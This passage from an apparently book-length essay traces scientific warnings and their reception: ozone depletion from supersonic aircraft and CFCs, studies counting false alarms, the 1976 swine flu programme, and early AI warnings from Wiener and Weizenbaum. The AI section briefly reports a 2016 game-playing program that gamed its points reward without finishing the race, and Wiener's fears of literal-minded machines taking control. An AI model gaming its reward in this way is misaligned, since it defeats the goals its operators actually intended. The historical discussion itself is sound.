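Congress stopped paying for the American aircraft that month, largely because of its cost and noise. In *Harold S. Johnston*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, Somorjai (2016) judges that Johnston's work had only a slight effect on plans for the aircraft but transformed research on the stratosphere. Johnston published a fuller paper in *Science* that August, and the next month Congress set up the Climatic Impact Assessment Program, which ran until 1975. Its researchers made the first measurements of nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere.

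The table shows how the estimated effect of supersonic aircraft changed. The calculations assumed different fleets and emissions, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Change in ozone |
|---|---|---|
| March 1971 | Park and London | −1.8% |
| 1971 | Johnston, repeating their calculation | −49% |
| August 1971 | Johnston, in *Science* | −3% to −23% |
| 1972 | Lawrence Livermore Laboratory | −33% |
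| 1975 | Livermore | −10% |
| 1977 to mid-1980 | Livermore | an increase |
| 1981 | Livermore | about −5% |
| 1982 to 1988 | Livermore | about −10% |
| 1998 | NASA | −0.4% |

From 1972 to 1981 the Livermore group assumed the same emissions and air movements. Its results changed because chemists kept finding new compounds in the stratosphere and measuring reactions more accurately. Johnston admitted that the history might look like a "comedy of errors", but thought one should expect this from people working out a hard problem.

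Measurements available in 1979 also suggested that the predicted increase in ozone was unreliable. The models produced far more nitric acid than instruments on aircraft and balloons had detected, apparently because they contained too much hydroxyl, a reactive fragment of water. In 1980 several laboratories found that other compounds use up hydroxyl much faster than chemists had thought. When the Livermore group used the new rates, its model again predicted a decrease in ozone. In 1979 a government could have judged the calculation's reliability better from the nitric acid discrepancy than from the predicted change in ozone.

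NASA's 1998 figure came from a ten-year programme and applied to the Northern Hemisphere. Johnston (2001), in *Harold Johnston Festschrift*, gives the likely range as a 2.5% loss of ozone to a 0.5% gain. He accepted the finding, but it was for 500 planes with much cleaner engines. Efficient engines of the time would have emitted 30 to 60 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilogram of fuel at the planned speed, and in 1989 NASA had set a target of 5 grams. Seven groups' calculations, published in 1993, gave an average ozone loss of 0.1% at 5 grams and 2.4% at 45. The 1998 figure was therefore small partly because engineers had taken the warning into account.

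The fleet proposed in 1971 never flew, so nobody tested the forecast of a 49% ozone loss directly, but it was almost certainly far too high. Still, Johnston's warning hardly seems a false alarm, since it led engineers to plan a different engine and the loss still depended on how high and how fast the planes flew. In 1999 the National Research Council advised anyone proposing another type of stratospheric aircraft to redo the calculations, because very preliminary studies suggested that even faster planes could do devastating damage.

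### Assumptions on both sides

In 1973 a British team, Goldsmith and colleagues, answered Johnston with evidence from nuclear weapons tests. The heat of a nuclear explosion makes nitrogen oxides out of air, and they calculated that the tests had put about as much into the stratosphere as a large fleet of Concordes would. Ozone had not noticeably fallen, so they expected the aircraft to do no harm either.

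The physicist Brian Martin (1979) compares this paper with Johnston's in *The Bias of Science* and argues that both rest on defensible assumptions that happened to favour their conclusions. Johnston assumed that nitrogen oxides would stay in the stratosphere for two years, when anything from one to two years was easy to defend. He also had to guess how far they would spread. For planes flying at 20 kilometres, he tried layers at 20–21, 19–23, 17–25 and 15–31 kilometres, which gave ozone losses of 3%, 12%, 23% and 20%. Every layer is centred above 20 kilometres, where nitrogen oxides generally do more damage. Martin thought it more natural to centre the layers on the height of the planes.

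Goldsmith and colleagues assumed that nitrogen oxides from a bomb and from an aircraft would have the same effect, although they enter the stratosphere at different heights and times. They also did not discuss whether rain inside the rising cloud might have washed out some of the bombs' nitrogen oxides, though Johnston had raised this with Goldsmith at a conference.

Their test was also less sensitive than it looked. Two Livermore scientists calculated that the bombs should have reduced ozone by at most 4%, in 1963, and by 1% five years later. Johnston compared this with the long record from Arosa in Switzerland and found that natural variation would have hidden a change of that size in either direction. A better test came in August 1972, when a burst of protons from the Sun produced large amounts of nitrogen oxides high above the Arctic within days. A satellite recorded a marked loss of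 ozone there between 35 and 50 kilometres. This agreed fairly well with the theory for the upper stratosphere, but the effect at the altitudes where airliners would fly remained uncertain.

Martin did not accuse anyone of dishonesty, and he warned readers that he was pushing an argument too. He traced the difference mainly to the burden of proof. He quoted Johnston, who said in 1972 that the burden "should be on those who would add NOx to the stratosphere". Goldsmith and colleagues seem to have thought that the people warning of harm had to prove it. Martin also pointed out that the United States was about to give up its aircraft when Johnston began, while Britain had spent years and a lot of money on Concorde. This may explain why two competent teams interpreted the same uncertainty so differently, but it does not refute either paper.

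### A warning worth investigating

In 1981, Johnston thought that chemists had had ample grounds in 1971 to call for a study of the aircraft, but that nobody could prove the aircraft safe or unsafe in either 1971 or 1981. Martin's criticism does not undermine this distinction.

The difference can be put into numbers. By the same rule as for cigarettes, cancelling the project makes sense when p, the probability that the warning is true, is above C / (C + H), where C is the cost of acting on a false warning and H the cost of ignoring a true one. Now suppose that the project will go ahead unless someone investigates, and that a study costing S would settle the matter. The study has an expected benefit of pH, so it is worth paying for when

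p > S / H.

If H is $10 billion, C is $5 billion and S is $20 million, a government should cancel the project outright only if p is above one in three, but it should pay for the study if p is above one in 500. These figures are invented, and a real study is worth less because it may not settle the question. Still, a warning can easily be worth studying and later turn out to be wrong, and the person who gave it will not have been foolish to do so.

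Johnston did well in 1971 by this standard. He described how the harm would happen, found a mistake in the main calculation suggesting that the aircraft were safe, and made a modest request. He deserves less credit for his specific percentages, and his paper would have been better if it had emphasised 3% as much as 23%.

### Molina, Rowland and the spray cans

Research on aircraft soon drew attention to chlorine, which also destroys ozone catalytically:

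Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The stratosphere seemed to contain little chlorine until Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what becomes of CFCs. These gases hardly react with anything, which makes them useful, and rain does not wash them out, so they stay in the air for decades. In a June 1974 paper in *Nature*, Molina and Rowland reasoned that CFCs must eventually drift above most of the ozone, where ultraviolet light would break them up and release their chlorine.

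The manufacturers responded with arguments, research money and abuse. They said, correctly, that nobody had observed any loss of ozone, and they paid for some useful measurements. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were a health hazard. That year the company's chairman reportedly called the theory a science fiction tale. A trade magazine, *Aerosol Age*, speculated that Rowland might be working for the KGB. Like the tobacco companies, the industry also publicised scientists who shared its doubts.

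Some of the doubters needed no encouragement. James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, had invented the detector that first found CFCs throughout the atmosphere, and Molina and Rowland depended on his measurements. In 1973 he had written that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard". After the warning he said that Rowland was behaving like a missionary and called for "a bit of British caution". He had a point about the numbers, which soon changed a great deal. But caution can mean either waiting for better evidence before restricting a product or restricting it until the evidence is better. Fermi and Szilard had disagreed in a similar way in 1939, when each called himself conservative.

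Rowland's campaigning hurt his standing among chemists. For about ten years, chemistry departments rarely invited him to lecture, and many colleagues thought a scientist should publish his results and leave policy to others. The National Academy of Sciences still elected him a member in 1978. The objection to his campaigning was a dismissal because his call for a ban on spray cans had no bearing on how chlorine atoms react.

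Rowland also published evidence that weakened his own case. In 1976 he and his colleagues reported that chlorine combines more readily than they had assumed with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate, which does not attack ozone. Estimates of the damage dropped sharply for a time, and the Academy delayed its first report to account for the finding. A scientist who has published evidence against his own argument is easier to believe when he says the danger remains.

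The Academy estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC production continued at about its current rate. Its estimate rose from about 7% in 1976 to more than 16% in 1979, then fell to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but plans to restrict other uses stalled as the estimates fell. Someone judging the dispute by those estimates in 1984 might well have said that Rowland had found a real but modest problem and exaggerated it.

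Waiting for firmer numbers was riskier with CFCs than with aircraft. If a gas stays in the stratosphere for an average of τ years, the share left t years after emissions stop is about

e^(−t/τ).

Using Johnston's residence time of two years, less than 1% of the nitrogen oxides from aircraft would remain ten years after airlines grounded their planes. The CFC used in most refrigerators lasts for about a century, so about 90% of it would remain ten years after emissions stopped. Waiting to see ozone loss before acting on CFCs therefore also meant accepting many more years of loss.

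### The hole that nobody had predicted

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported measurements from Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast. Ozone levels overhead in October, during the Antarctic spring, had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. A hundred Dobson units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground level. A NASA satellite had recorded low values too, but its software had flagged them as probable errors, and the scientists responsible were still checking them.

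No model had predicted an ozone loss of a third over one continent in one season. The Academy had most recently forecast a global average loss of 2–4%, after many more years of emissions.

Somorjai credits Susan Solomon, who had studied under both Johnston and Crutzen, with the first correct explanation. Solomon published it in 1986 with three colleagues, one of whom was Rowland. Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is normally locked up in two compounds that leave ozone alone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. They hardly react with each other as gases. During the Antarctic winter, however, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air that becomes cold enough for clouds to form, and on the surface of the cloud particles the two compounds react quickly:

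HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles, which removes the nitrogen that would otherwise bind the chlorine again. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine molecules (Cl₂) into atoms, which begin destroying ozone. Molina and his wife Luisa showed in 1987 that two molecules of chlorine monoxide (ClO) can react with each other and release their chlorine without free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at that height.

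Other scientists had serious alternatives to the CFC explanation. Some meteorologists thought that rising air was carrying ozone-poor air up from below. Another group blamed nitrogen oxides that the active Sun had produced around 1980. These explanations led to different predictions, so researchers could test them. Nitrogen oxides were unusually scarce inside the hole, which ruled out the solar theory. In September 1987 a NASA aircraft flew into the hole from southern Chile and found that ozone dropped where chlorine monoxide rose.

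The modellers had missed all this because they included only reactions between gases. Better measurements of those reactions had lowered the estimate to 2–4%, but could not show what would happen on a surface the models left out. Nuclear physicists had made a similar mistake before 1939, when they judged atomic energy by the reactions they already knew.

Surface reactions had the opposite effect on the estimate for aircraft. Outside the polar regions, tiny droplets of sulphuric acid help turn nitrogen oxides into nitric acid. This makes extra nitrogen oxides from planes less important and leaves more chlorine free to attack ozone. Johnston reports that the calculated ozone loss from supersonic aircraft fell almost to zero once modellers included such reactions. The measured worldwide loss from CFCs was still much larger than the models could explain.

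Molina and Rowland were right that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, but wrong about where the worst loss would first appear. They had expected it high in the stratosphere, over many decades. Their warning was better than any of the forecasts based on it, because it depended on a few steps that later measurements confirmed, while the forecasts needed a complete list of reactions. They shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Crutzen.

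### The Montreal Protocol and the recovery

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, two weeks before scientists announced the first results from the Antarctic flights. The treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Its negotiators acted after more than ten years of shifting estimates, while the cause of the hole was still disputed. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman was still telling senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month an international panel reported that ozone had also fallen over the Northern Hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments then strengthened the treaty until it required an almost complete phase-out.

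The UN's Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. In the last full scientific assessment, from 2022, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Scientists have published the executive summary of the next assessment, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the full report for the end of 2026.

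The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to whether the treaty is working. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, and reports that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

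The recovery dates could still slip. The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that governments allowed this because they assumed only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. Emissions from these uses are now delaying the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions and space debris could together delay it by up to a decade.

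## How often are warnings false?

A list of vindicated critics, however long, cannot show how often critics are right. That would require counting the mistaken ones too, and people have forgotten most of them. Even so, people often cite cases like that of Molina and Rowland, who won a Nobel Prize for a warning that an industry had ridiculed, as a reason to listen to the next critic.

### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

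In Victorian Britain, doctors speculated in medical journals that the speed and jolting of trains might injure the brain and cause outbreaks of violent madness. Few people know about this warning now because it was false. If it had been correct, histories of public health would describe it.

Historians, journalists and campaigners all have reasons to prefer cases where experts ignored a true warning and people died. A case where experts ignored a false warning and nothing happened makes a dull story. This is a form of selection bias: true warnings are more likely to enter the record, so the record makes warnings look more reliable than they are. (The collider fears are an exception, because people remember how dramatic the predicted disaster was.)

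The European Environment Agency has published two large collections of case studies under the title *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. According to the agency's *More or less precaution?*, only five of the 34 case studies describe governments taking precautions. Most of the others concern hazards that governments were late to act on, such as asbestos and leaded petrol. The editors had good reason to choose such cases, since they wanted to learn from mistakes, but a reader who took them for a fair sample would conclude that nearly every warning is true.

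A warning can also look false because people acted on it. In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers stored the year as two digits and might fail on 1 January 2000. They spent years fixing the software, little went wrong, and many people now remember the episode as a panic.

### The 88 cases

The main attempt to count false warnings came out of an argument about the precautionary principle, the idea that governments need not wait for full scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible harm. Critics say the principle leads to rules against dangers that don't exist. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tested this by gathering 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation.

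Hansen and colleagues searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of their cases came from four works, all written by people who thought false alarms were common or wanted to study them. They then compared each allegation with the conclusions of international scientific panels, or with national reviews or journal articles if no panel had reported recently.

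A case counted as a "regulatory false positive" only if it met two conditions. First, the authorities suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Second, later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. "High confidence" comes from a scale used in climate science, where it means 67–95% confidence.

In 2013, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, listed a verdict on every case. The totals are as follows.

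| Category | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | There was a hazard, and people or wildlife were exposed to it | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Unregulated alarm | Somebody raised an alarm, but no rule followed | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | The complaint about regulation considers one harm and leaves out others | 7 | Second-hand smoke and breast cancer |
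| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one risk may increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False positive | Both conditions hold | 4 | Saccharin |

The warning about nitrites in bacon was reasonable, because they can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978 American regulators responded reasonably by keeping nitrites in bacon while lowering the permitted level and requiring a form of vitamin C, or a similar chemical, that blocks the harmful reaction.

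Four of the 88 cases, under 5%, were confirmed false alarms. If all 32 unresolved risks proved harmless, there would be 36 false alarms, or 41%. Many of the 32 may stay unresolved for a long time, because it is hard to prove that something is safe. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

Three of the four false alarms were about saccharin, irradiated food and a corn disease. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but most scientists now think it does not do so in people. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission to sterilise canned bacon with radiation after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. Later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971 the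 Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected Southern corn leaf blight to ruin the harvest as it had the year before. The blight came back but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

Hansen and Tickner argue that mistaken regulation tends to be short-lived because regulators can catch it quickly, but their own irradiation case counts against this. After the decision on bacon, regulators took fifteen years to approve irradiated spices, in 1983, and they approved irradiated meat even later.

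### Swine flu in 1976

The fourth false alarm was the most expensive. Early in 1976, an influenza virus resembling the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 infected recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One soldier died, and blood tests showed that the virus had spread to more than 200 recruits. Americans under 50 had no antibodies to it.

David Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency responsible for epidemics. He and a colleague describe the decision in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). Manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, which would have delayed production by months, so the CDC's advisers recommended vaccinating the whole country. One adviser wanted to make the vaccine and store it until the virus reappeared, but the others did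 not pursue this. President Ford announced the programme in March.

Evidence soon appeared that the virus was mild. When British researchers gave it to six volunteers, only four developed symptoms, all minor. The programme went ahead and vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis, in people who had received the vaccine. It affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. The government stopped the programme on 16 December, and more than 4,100 lawsuits followed. Swine flu did not return anywhere in the world that winter.

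Sencer lost his job but never thought the decision was wrong. He and Millar write that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), who wrote the official inquiry, were more critical. They point out that a pandemic had always been less likely than not, and that nearly all of Sencer's advisers had told him so. They thought the government should have made the vaccine at once but injected no one until there was a clear trigger, such as a second outbreak.

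The absence of a pandemic does not prove that the warning was mistaken. If the chance of a pandemic was one in ten, no pandemic would follow a correct warning nine times out of ten. But health officials were proud of refusing to put a number on the danger, according to Neustadt and Fineberg, so nobody could say afterwards whether they had overestimated it. The lack of a number also made it hard to change course when the British results came in. The inquiry suggested that officials who would not give odds should at least say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

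### Did the study call too many risks real?

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) thought counting false alarms was an excellent idea but that Hansen and colleagues had done it badly. In his view, they had labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence that anyone had been or could be harmed. They sometimes did so because a company had contaminated its own product or because nobody knew of a safe threshold. In other cases, they treated regulators' deliberately high estimates as true values, or a disputed statistical association as proof of cause. Classifying risks this way would produce a low count of false alarms even if there were many.

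The standards look lopsided. Hansen and colleagues required high confidence in safety before they would call a case a false alarm, but only a hazard and some exposure before they would call it a real risk. For example, they listed a 1998 case in Sydney as a real risk. The authorities there advised residents to boil their water after tests apparently found huge numbers of a parasite in the supply. Specialists still disagree about whether the tests were right, and nobody found a clear increase in illness.

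Acid rain is a more defensible example. Most American forests showed no known damage, but a federal review in 1996 found that acid rain had harmed high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern states. Predictions that forests would die across the country were therefore wrong, as were claims that acid rain was harmless.

Hansen and colleagues published a reply to Cox. In 2013 Hansen and Tickner accepted that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they were confident that few of the 88 were false alarms. That conclusion seems likely to hold even if much of Cox's criticism is right. If half of the 28 "real" risks were harmless, confirmed false alarms would rise from four to 18, still only about a fifth of the 88.

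The political scientist Wildavsky reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *But Is It True?* (1995). He and his students examined the evidence on subjects including DDT, asbestos, acid rain and global warming. In the words of the *New York Times Book Review*, he found that apart from ozone depletion, claims of imminent catastrophe were "mostly false, unproven, or negligible". Hansen and Tickner, who cite him for seven of their 88 cases, judged five of those seven to be real risks, one a trade-off and one unresolved.

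Part of this disagreement is about facts, and Wildavsky was wrong about global warming. But much of it comes from how each side describes the same evidence. Wildavsky would call a risk "unproven" when Hansen and Tickner would say the jury is still out, and he might call a small risk "negligible" when they would call it "real". They disagree about who has the burden of proof, as the British and American scientists did over Concorde.

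### Counting warnings instead of rules

However many of the 88 cases were false alarms, that number does not measure how often outsiders' warnings are false. The study counts regulations, and in most of the confirmed false alarms the government acted on advice from its own specialists or on laboratory results. In the swine flu case, it was the sceptics who struggled to be heard.

Hansen and Tickner also exclude alarms that never led to a rule, including false warnings that experts rightly rejected. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children suggesting that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might be linked to autism. Large studies found no link, and ten of the authors later withdrew their support for the finding. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner classify the case as an unregulated alarm. But the alarm was false, and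 it did harm because fewer British parents had their children vaccinated.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, meaning real dangers that governments failed to regulate. Their list cannot support this comparison because it contains only cases that somebody had already called overregulation, while the false negatives come from a separate collection whose editors chose them because they were false negatives. The study does show that many critics of regulation were careless about their examples.

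Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used decades of hindsight to judge warnings from 31 public controversies about technology and health between 1948 and 1971. He found that 18 warnings were valid and 13 (about 42%) were false. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more often than those from government officials or campaign groups. The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was true.

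Mazur's result favours adjacent experts such as Patterson, who had a laboratory and data, over people who had only a suspicion. Rachel Carson is an exception, since she wrote her warning about pesticides as an author, not as a research scientist. The 31 warnings Mazur studied had all become public controversies, so his list excludes any that experts quietly rejected and no newspaper took up. The share of false warnings among all those that reach a field's journals and inboxes is probably much higher than 42%, but nobody has measured it.

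### The chance that a rejected warning is true

Even without a measured rate, one can work out how the answer depends on the assumptions. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that a field receives 100 warnings, of which 5 are true and 95 false. It rejects 95% of the false ones, or 90.25 on average, and 60% of the true ones, or 3. The share of rejected warnings that are true is then

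3 / (3 + 90.25) ≈ 3.2%.

In general, let b be the share of all warnings that are true, m the share of true warnings that the field rejects, and s the share of false warnings that it rejects. The chance that a rejected warning is true is

bm / [bm + (1 − b)s].

The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Share of rejected warnings that are true |
|---|---|
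| None | 3.2% |
| Only 1 warning in 100 is true | 0.6% |
| 20 warnings in 100 are true | 13.6% |
| The field rejects 20% of true warnings | 1.1% |
| The field rejects 95% of true warnings | 5.0% |
| The field rejects 50% of false warnings | 5.9% |

The share of warnings that are true to begin with matters most and is the least well known. If that share is Mazur's 18 in 31, the answer would be 47%.

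A field's rejection of a warning can be weak evidence that the warning is false, even if the field rejects nearly all false warnings. If it rejects 95% of false warnings but also 60% of true ones, its rejection lowers the probability that a warning is true only from 5% to 3.2%. If it rejects true and false warnings equally often, the probability stays at 5%, as Goldman's condition implies. In the last row, the field rejects true warnings more often than false ones, so a rejection makes the warning slightly more likely to be true. This could happen if a field resisted warnings most when they threatened its work.

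The example also shows how strong selection bias can be. If historians write about all 3 true warnings that the field rejected but only 3 of the 90 false ones, half of the rejected warnings in the history books will be true. A reader of those books would put the chance that a rejected warning is true at 50%, when it is about 3%.

Even so, a 3% chance that a rejected warning is true can justify acting on it. By the rule used earlier for cigarettes, acting makes sense when the harm is more than about 30 times the cost of acting, because there are about 30 false warnings for each true one. A labelling rule for a possible poison might easily pass this test. The case for acting is stronger when the harm is irreversible, since a government can repeal a needless rule but cannot quickly remove a long-lived gas from the stratosphere.

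This reasoning can also justify acting on too many warnings, because anyone can describe an enormous harm. A government that acted on all 93 rejected warnings would be wrong in about 90 cases. According to Mazur's publisher, false alarms waste money, cause needless fear, and lead people to stop believing regulators when the next danger comes.

Reviewing a warning again usually takes fewer resources than acting on it at once. Suppose independent reviewers re-examine the 93 rejected warnings and flag 80% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. They will flag about 2.4 true warnings and 9 false ones, so a flagged warning has a 21% chance of being true, compared with 3% for the rejected warnings as a whole. The reviewers would have to be independent in Goldman's sense, because people who repeated the field's first opinion would add no new information.

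The example treats every warning as either true or false. In discussing a similar scheme for chemicals that may cause cancer, the National Academies noted that actual problems are seldom so clear-cut. Johnston's warning about aircraft and ozone would be hard to classify as either true or false.

The average rate of false warnings is also little help in judging a particular warning once somebody has explained how the harm would happen and others have checked the explanation. Warnings of human extinction don't even have a useful average because, as with the colliders, nobody would be alive to count a disaster if it happened.

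## Warnings that AI researchers rejected, 1960 to 2022

AI researchers have been answering warnings about their work for more than sixty years. Some came from people who knew computers well. Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computing machines in the 1930s, said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener gave a longer warning, and one of the field's best programmers published a reply.

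### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener was a mathematician at MIT who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He thought about learning machines but did not program them, which made him an adjacent expert. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. One of his examples was a program at IBM that played checkers. Programs of this kind rate each position by adding up features such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move:

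score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ.

The programmer chooses the features, and the program reviews past games and adjusts the features' weights to match those associated with winning. Wiener wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the program could beat the person who had programmed it.

Wiener thought such machines could be dangerous because they were fast, so people might not understand what a machine was doing until after it had done the damage. They would also follow instructions literally, like the enchanted broom in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which keeps fetching water until the boy nearly drowns. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each bottle costs 6 cents to make and sells for 10 cents, and that the factory can sell a million a month. If the machine makes three million a month, it is following its instructions,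 but the owner spends $180,000 to take in $100,000. A machine that learned strategy from war games might likewise win on points and destroy the country. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire".

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program and reported that it learned to play better than he did, published a refutation in *Science* that September. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argues that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what someone put in comes out, and that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer supplied.

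Samuel knew the program better than anyone, and his rebuttal was right that nothing in it wanted to beat him. But Wiener's argument did not require a machine with a will of its own, since the broom in his example is dangerous because it obeys. Samuel's account of subsidiary intentions is also a fair description of how the harm would happen. A machine told to make bottles might derive the aim of buying more glass, and its owner would not necessarily approve of an aim just because it followed from an instruction.

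Two later events illustrate Wiener's warnings. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same three targets, and it scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. This was a small-scale version of the failure Wiener described in his bottle factory example. His point about speed applied even to machines that were not clever. In 2012 faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in the 45 minutes it took the staff to stop it. But by 2022 no machine had taken control of mankind, the catastrophe Wiener feared most.

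Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, dismissed Wiener's later worries as an "almost paranoid obsession" and thought that the benefits of computers had shown them to be largely unjustified. The benefits were real, but the computers of 1981 were far less capable than the machines Wiener had in mind. Samuel also pointed out that Wiener had thought in 1952 that computers could not do information processing, which became their main use. Wiener was therefore not a reliable forecaster, although in that case he had expected too little of machines.

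### Weizenbaum and his reviewers

Joseph Weizenbaum, who taught computer science at MIT, dissented from within the field. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* came out in 1976.

*Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) summarizes the book as arguing that it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because some human experience cannot be put into language. In Buchanan's summary, the book concludes that it is wrong to give computers tasks that call for understanding and empathy. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* quotes Weizenbaum's own version, that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand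 wisdom". In a 1972 passage reproduced in *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum also warned that if no human answers for what a machine says, nobody has any basis for challenging it.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly. His best objection was that Weizenbaum wanted scientists to give up some research because it was "obscene", whether or not it was dangerous or would fail. A standard that vague could be used to forbid almost anything. McCarthy also asked what could be wrong with a computer psychotherapist if it cured people.

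McCarthy repeatedly attributed Weizenbaum's book to "new left" politics and told readers that quarrels over appointments at MIT lay behind it. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) compared the first charge to calling someone a "pinko" and called the second indecent. He also showed that McCarthy had misread him. McCarthy had listed as a main point of the book that computers could not be made to reason as powerfully as humans, but Weizenbaum had written that he saw no way to put a limit on a computer's intelligence. On therapy, Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects.

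McCarthy's remarks about politics and MIT were plain dismissals. His other two objections addressed Weizenbaum's arguments, though a calculation or measurement cannot settle a moral argument.

Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who worked with AI researchers there, wrote better reviews of Weizenbaum's book. Weizenbaum had advised against any project with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects. Buchanan replied that this would rule out most interesting research on energy or transport. Weizenbaum had also written, about recombinant DNA, that scientists should not need to explain a decision to stop dangerous research. Buchanan thought this was no better than assuming that one's research needs no justification, because the public needs scientists' reasons to make informed decisions. He agreed that programs were often too complex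 for anyone to understand, and proposed building ones that could show their reasoning.

Lederberg (1976), in *Weizenbaum book*, did not trust Weizenbaum, or anyone else, to decide in advance which inventions were dangerous. In his view, machines that understood speech might make mass wiretapping irresistible, but they might also free millions of office workers from typing. He also accepted much of what Samuel had denied. He thought complex programs would have to grow in ways their authors had not written out in detail, and that people should trust them only as far as experience had tested them.

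That September, as Stanford prepared to print the three reviews together, Weizenbaum (1976) noted that Lederberg seemed to have revised his text in response to comments, but that McCarthy seemed unwilling to. Lederberg (1976) said in *Weizenbaum book reviews* that his revisions amounted to one sentence.

A shorter version of McCarthy's review appeared in *Physics Today*. In *Book-review complaint*, Greenberger (1977), a physicist in New York, objected that the magazine had let "the wolf tend the sheep", since Weizenbaum had criticised McCarthy's work in the book. He wanted a reviewer who was knowledgeable but uninvolved. Such people were scarce, and all three Stanford reviewers were connected with AI research.

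Weizenbaum was right about surveillance. He had predicted that governments would use speech recognition to listen in on people, and documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed the US National Security Agency turning recorded calls into searchable text. The evidence on therapy is more favourable to McCarthy. In 2025 a team at Dartmouth College reported a randomised trial in which people who used a therapy chatbot for four weeks improved more than people on a waiting list. Weizenbaum would have said, correctly, that a trial of symptoms can't measure what he was worried about, but that also makes his claim very hard to check.

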